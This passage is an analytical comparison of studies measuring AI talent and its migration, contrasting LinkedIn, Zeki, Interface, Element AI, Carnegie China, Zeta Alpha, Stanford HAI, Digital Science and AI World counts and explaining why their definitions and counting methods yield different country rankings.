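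LinkedIn defines AI talent much more broadly than Zeki does. It counts members who list at least two AI engineering skills or have held a job that requires AI skills, so the group includes many data scientists and engineers who have never published anything. The two measures therefore differ greatly in scale. A rate of 1.2 per 10,000 means a net gain of 12,000 people for every 100 million members, compared with Zeki's 312 for the whole country.

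The LinkedIn figure is also a rate, so it can fall because membership grows. If arrivals and departures stayed the same but membership rose by 10%, the rate would drop by about 9%. LinkedIn doesn't solve the problem with China either. A Chinese student who joins the site after reaching California has no earlier location to change, so LinkedIn doesn't record the move.

Both datasets show that more AI workers were still arriving in the United States than leaving in 2025. LinkedIn's rate covers only one year, so it can't confirm or refute the steep fall in Zeki's series.

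### The falling share of Chinese-trained workers

A third kind of evidence is the make-up of the American workforce. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, uses online professional profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs. It covers more than 1.6 million technical AI workers worldwide and compares April 2024 with September 2025. Like MacroPolo, Interface uses the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin.

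Over those 17 months, the China-trained share of the US AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, while the India-trained share rose from 15.6% to 19.0%. Interface links the drop in the China-trained share to researchers returning home because of suspicion and research restrictions in the United States and funding in China.

The figures don't establish that. If the American AI workforce had stayed the same size, the number of China-trained workers would have fallen by 27% in 17 months. The Carnegie follow-up found a 13% loss over six years. Its 100 researchers were more senior than most people in the Interface data, but a difference that large is still hard to believe. The number of China-trained workers could also have stayed constant while the number of other workers grew. The workforce would have had to grow by 38% to explain the whole change, which is a lot for 17 months, though slower growth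 could explain part of it.

The relative decline was also nearly the same everywhere. The China-trained share fell by the same 27% in France (from 6.2% to 4.5%) and by 29% in Singapore (from 15.3% to 10.8%). American visa policy can't explain that pattern. Better opportunities in China might explain it, as might a change in how well the underlying data cover people with Chinese degrees.

The data may be unreliable. Interface sorted the profiles with a language model, which agreed with human labels in 80 of 100 test cases. Random mistakes alone wouldn't create a trend, but a change in how profiles were selected could, and Interface introduced its current classification a year after the first snapshot. Some of the other changes are implausibly large for 17 months. For example, the domestically trained share of Finland's AI workforce rose from 50.2% to 59.1%. Interface advises treating small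 changes in its gender figures as early signals, and the same caution makes sense here.

Interface's data also covers China poorly, because few people there use the professional networks that supply the profiles. Interface therefore can't check whether the missing workers went to Beijing or Shanghai.

The rise in Interface's India-trained share seems to conflict with the collapse in moves from India that Zeki reports, but both could be true. Indian engineers already in America can move into AI jobs, and Interface counts many software and data workers who would not qualify as Zeki's "top talent". The contrast is another reason not to treat a change in either dataset as a direct count of people arriving.

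Interface provides some evidence that departures have increased, which would reduce the net flow into the United States even if arrivals held steady. The share of US workers switching to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. These are presumably percentages of people changing jobs. Interface also reports that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, for the first time in the period it has studied.

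### Students are the better warning

The most direct evidence of fewer arrivals concerns students. Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell by 46% in a year, and arrivals of Chinese students by 26%. These figures count only arrivals, so departures don't affect them. They cover students in every subject, so the decline among future AI researchers could be smaller or larger.

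If AI students followed the same pattern, the effect on the workforce would be substantial. Non-residents earn 67% of master's degrees in AI-related software fields at American universities, according to Interface. Employers would notice a shortage of new master's graduates first, and the loss of PhD students would become visible at conferences such as NeurIPS some years later.

Recent visa changes are mostly too new to appear in any of these datasets. In September 2025, the month of Interface's second snapshot, the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. It also proposed fixed time limits on student visas. Many graduates now work in the country for up to three years after their degrees, and the limits would stop them from doing so. These measures could reduce arrivals and make it harder for students already in America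 to stay.

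## Which country has the most AI talent?

The answer depends on who counts as AI talent. In 2017, Element AI, a Montreal start-up that built AI software for businesses, put the world total below 10,000 people. That December, the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, put it at 300,000. CSET attributed the difference to the lack of an accepted definition of an "AI expert".

Tencent counted 200,000 people already working and about 100,000 still studying, according to Slashdot. Slashdot also quoted a complaint that the study gave little detail on its method. The same study found fewer than 1,000 people able to steer AI research, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Element AI had looked only for people active at academic AI conferences over the previous seven years.

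### Element AI's three definitions

In February 2018 Element AI made another count, searching LinkedIn for people with PhDs whose profiles mentioned AI concepts, such as deep learning, and programming tools, such as Python or TensorFlow. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI* gives the total as 22,064 people, including 9,010 in the United States, 1,861 in Britain and 1,154 in Canada. A stricter search for more specialised tools found 6,138.

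The search also limited the year of the PhD. Without that limit, the world total rose fourfold, to as many as 90,000, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). IndustryWeek says Element AI looked for PhDs earned since 2015, while BetaKit says it looked for PhDs earned no later than 2015, so that everyone had some work experience. BetaKit gives a sensible reason for the limit, but the numbers fit IndustryWeek's version better. Under BetaKit's version, about 68,000 people would have earned their PhDs in the two years or so after 2015, three times as many as in all earlier years.

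China's absence from the top three means little, because few people there used LinkedIn. Element AI acknowledged the bias towards Western, English-language sources. The company had a commercial reason to make talent look scarce, since companies that can't hire their own experts are more likely to buy AI services.

Element AI (2019) found about 22,400 people who had published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. Its previous report had covered only three conferences. The 22,400 are easy to confuse with the 22,064 people previously counted on LinkedIn, but they are a different group. The LinkedIn count rose 66% in about a year, to 36,524. Universities can't expand the supply of experts that fast, so much of the increase probably came from people adding AI to their profiles.

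BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* indicates that 46% of authors at 21 conferences worked for American employers and 11% for Chinese ones. The article describes them as people in the AI industry, but the figures for the top five countries add up to 72%, the same share it gives for conference authors in those countries. MacroPolo found 59% and 11% for NeurIPS 2019. The American lead was therefore smaller across the 21 conferences than at NeurIPS alone, while China's share was the same.

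In its third report, published in October 2020, Element AI (2020) counted 477,956 people in technical AI roles. It said it had added machine-learning engineers, data architects and people who put AI systems into use because companies needed all of them to turn research into products. It still found people through what they reported about themselves on social media. To measure research, it stopped counting conference authors and instead counted people who posted papers on arXiv, an open website for papers that may not be peer reviewed. It said conferences understate how fast the field is growing because they have limited places.

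Element AI's headline total rose more than twentyfold from 2018 to 2020, from 22,064 to 477,956. Very little of that increase can be growth in the number of experts, because most of the people in the 2020 count would not have met the 2018 count's PhD requirement. Element AI also noted that few people employed in the industry did fundamental research.

### How many researchers work abroad

Element AI found in 2019 that about a third of researchers worked outside the country where they had earned their PhD, according to VentureBeat. MacroPolo put the share of top-tier researchers working abroad at 55% for 2019 and 42% for 2022. MacroPolo's percentages are higher mainly because it measures moves from the country of the undergraduate degree, and many researchers change countries between that degree and the PhD.

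If someone with a first degree from Tsinghua and a PhD from Stanford joins Google in California, MacroPolo counts them as working abroad, while Element AI counts them as having stayed. If they take a job at Tsinghua instead, MacroPolo counts them as working at home and Element AI counts them as having moved. If many Chinese PhD graduates returned home from America, Element AI's figure for researchers who have moved would therefore rise, while MacroPolo's figure for those working abroad would fall.

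Element AI's measure describes what happens after the PhD, which is useful for countries that train many foreigners. Canada gained 33% of its pool from abroad and lost 45%, while the United States gained 21% and lost 18%.

### The hundred most-cited papers

Counting researchers gives each one equal weight. Zeta Alpha, which makes a search tool for research papers, instead ranked countries by influence, using the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year (Zavrel, 2023, *Must read*). It dated each paper by its first appearance, usually as a preprint, took citation counts from Google Scholar and credited the paper once to each affiliation among its authors. When the country wasn't clear from the paper, it used the location of the organisation's headquarters.

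Authors in the United States contributed to 78 of the 100 most cited AI papers from 2020 and 68 of those from 2022, according to RTInsights' *Top 100 Most Cited AI Papers Signal Industry Direction* (2023). China came second and Britain third. In total output, however, Google ranked first from 2020 to 2022 with Tsinghua close behind, and three other Chinese universities made the top 20.

A top-100 list is a small and somewhat unstable sample. Zavrel counted citations for the 2022 papers only about two months after the year ended, so a paper from January had nearly a year longer to collect them than one from December. One paper made the list with 44 citations. In the next edition, 83 of the 100 papers were about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, so the list could barely reflect a country's strength in robotics or computer vision.

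That edition, *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs* (Parisot and Zavrel, 2024), covered papers from 2023. The United States remained first with a stable count, and China remained second but was growing faster. Britain fell out of the top three, mainly because Google merged its London subsidiary DeepMind, which had contributed six papers to the 2022 list, with its Google Brain team in April 2023. Parisot and Zavrel noted that the researchers had not necessarily moved.

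Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has its own top-100 series, which shows a steadier American decline.

| Papers in the AI Index's top 100 with authors in | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The AI Index credits each country once per paper, however many authors it has there. Zeta Alpha's country totals seem to follow the same rule, based on RTInsights' reading of them. But the AI Index takes citations from OpenAlex, identifies AI papers with an automatic classifier, and counted the citations later than Zeta Alpha did. For 2022, the AI Index lists 58 American papers and Zeta Alpha lists 68. Much of the drop from Zeta Alpha's 78 for 2020 to the AI Index's 64 for 2021 is therefore due to the change of list.

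Which country led in 2024 may depend on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. The AI Index lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. If at least six of those had no author in mainland China, China and Hong Kong together contributed to more of the top 100 than the United States did.

Some of the American decline may also reflect companies publishing less. Papers written entirely by industry fell from 17 of the top 100 in 2021 to 6 in 2024, and Parisot and Zavrel remarked on the growing secrecy of OpenAI and Google.

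The American lead narrows and then disappears when the cut-off is less selective. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that 36% of the most-cited 10% of AI articles had American authors and 31% had Chinese authors, while China led among all AI articles. Stanford HAI also found that China led in total AI publications and total citations for 2024, although it could not establish a country for 39% of the publications.

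### How joint papers change the ranking

The AI Index uses whole counting, so a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China gives each country one full credit. Under fractional counting, which MacroPolo used to rank institutions, the United States would get two-thirds of a credit and China one-third.

The choice can reverse a ranking. In this hypothetical set of ten papers, each of the three joint papers has one author in the United States and three in China.

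| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Four papers with authors only in the United States | 4 | 0 |
| Three papers with authors only in China | 0 | 3 |
| Three joint papers, whole counting | 3 | 3 |
| Three joint papers, fractional counting | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| **Total, whole counting** | **7** | **6** |
| **Total, fractional counting** | **4.75** | **5.25** |

Fractional counting is a better guide to talent than whole counting because it comes closer to showing where the authors are. Whole counting shows how many papers had at least one author in a given country.

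Joint papers visibly affect the AI Index's results. The ten places on its chart received a total of 119 credits in 2023 and 155 in 2024, so the top papers involved more countries on average. China's count rose from 34 to 41, but its share of the credits fell from 29% to 26%. The American share fell from 42% to 30%. China's gain in 2024 may therefore partly reflect more co-authorship, while the American decline appears in both the count and the share. A proper fractional count would require the author lists.

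### Headcounts with and without China

Stanford HAI also counts people, using data from Zeki, the company behind the migration figures. In these data, the United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore lead with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States. The AI Index concludes that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki's data leave out China.

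Digital Science, a British research-data company, did include China and reached the opposite result. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) puts the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000, identified through the company's Dimensions database of publications, grants and patents. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that this is more than America, Britain and Europe combined.

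China's 30,000 and America's 220,520 are not comparable, because Digital Science evidently defines the field much more narrowly than Zeki. If The Economist's comparison uses the same definition as Ellis, the three Western regions together have fewer than 30,000 active researchers. Zeki finds about 385,000 people in the United States, Britain and nine other European countries, more than twelve times as many. Digital Science also counts about 60,000 AI publications for 2024, compared with 258,000 in the AI Index.

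China leads in the Digital Science data, but nearly half of its researchers are still students, compared with around 30% in the West, according to City AM. The West would have more researchers who have finished their studies if its total were more than about three-quarters of China's, but Ellis gives no Western headcount. Students write many AI papers, so it makes sense to include them in a count of research capacity, but a company looking for experienced staff would care about the difference.

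### NeurIPS 2025, counted three ways

The best evidence that China has overtaken the United States comes from NeurIPS, the conference that MacroPolo used. Damien Ma, who ran MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang revived its tracker in September 2026 at Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Carnegie's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that 41% of NeurIPS 2025 authors worked in China and 34% in the United States. The gap by origin is far wider, with 57% holding first degrees from China and 13% from the United States.

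Ma and Yang covered more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, so random sampling error is small. But their sample includes only people with full career histories on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers fill in their own profiles (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). People with incomplete profiles may work in different places. Still, the United States would need to lead by about five points among the 60% of authors not covered to cancel China's seven-point lead.

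The Economist's study makes that unlikely. It randomly sampled 600 papers from the same conference and found that 37% of their almost 4,000 authors were at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones.

The size of the change since 2022 is less certain. Ma and Yang give the American share for that year as 46%, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang took 42% from the same MacroPolo study. The Carnegie article also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025. This figure almost certainly covers moves made over whole careers rather than in a single year, because it matches the difference between the number of people in the sample who work in the United States and the number who took their first degree there.

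AI World, a project that maps AI activity, analysed every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper rather than a sample. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) counted the different affiliations on each paper, so an author with both a university post and a company job can add two, while five authors from one laboratory add only one. This method favours places where researchers hold several jobs or where papers bring together many institutions. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) still found that China was the largest and fastest-growing contributor.

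The table compares these counts. It excludes CSET's stay rates because they track graduates of American universities and can't be used to rank countries.

| Study | Population | Unit | Place measured | Coverage of China | Leading country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element AI, 2018 | PhD-level specialists on LinkedIn | Person | Location on profile | Poor | United States (9,010) |
| Element AI, 2019 | Authors at 21 conferences | Person | Employer's country | Yes, at English-language conferences | United States (46%; China 11%) |
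| MacroPolo, 2022 data | NeurIPS authors | Person | Employer's headquarters | Yes | United States (42%; China 28%) |
| Carnegie China, 2025 data | NeurIPS authors with full career histories | Person | Current workplace | Yes | China (41%; United States 34%) |
| AI World, 2025 data | All accepted NeurIPS papers | Affiliation on a paper | Institution's location | Yes | China |
| Zeta Alpha, 2022 data | 100 most-cited AI papers | Paper, whole count | Authors' affiliations | Yes | United States (68) |
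| Stanford HAI, 2024 papers | 100 most-cited AI papers | Paper, whole count | Authors' affiliations | Yes, with Hong Kong separate | United States (46; China 41) |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 headcount | AI authors and inventors | Person | Country of residence | None | United States (220,520) |
| Digital Science, 2025 | Active AI researchers | Person | Country where active | Yes | China (30,000) |
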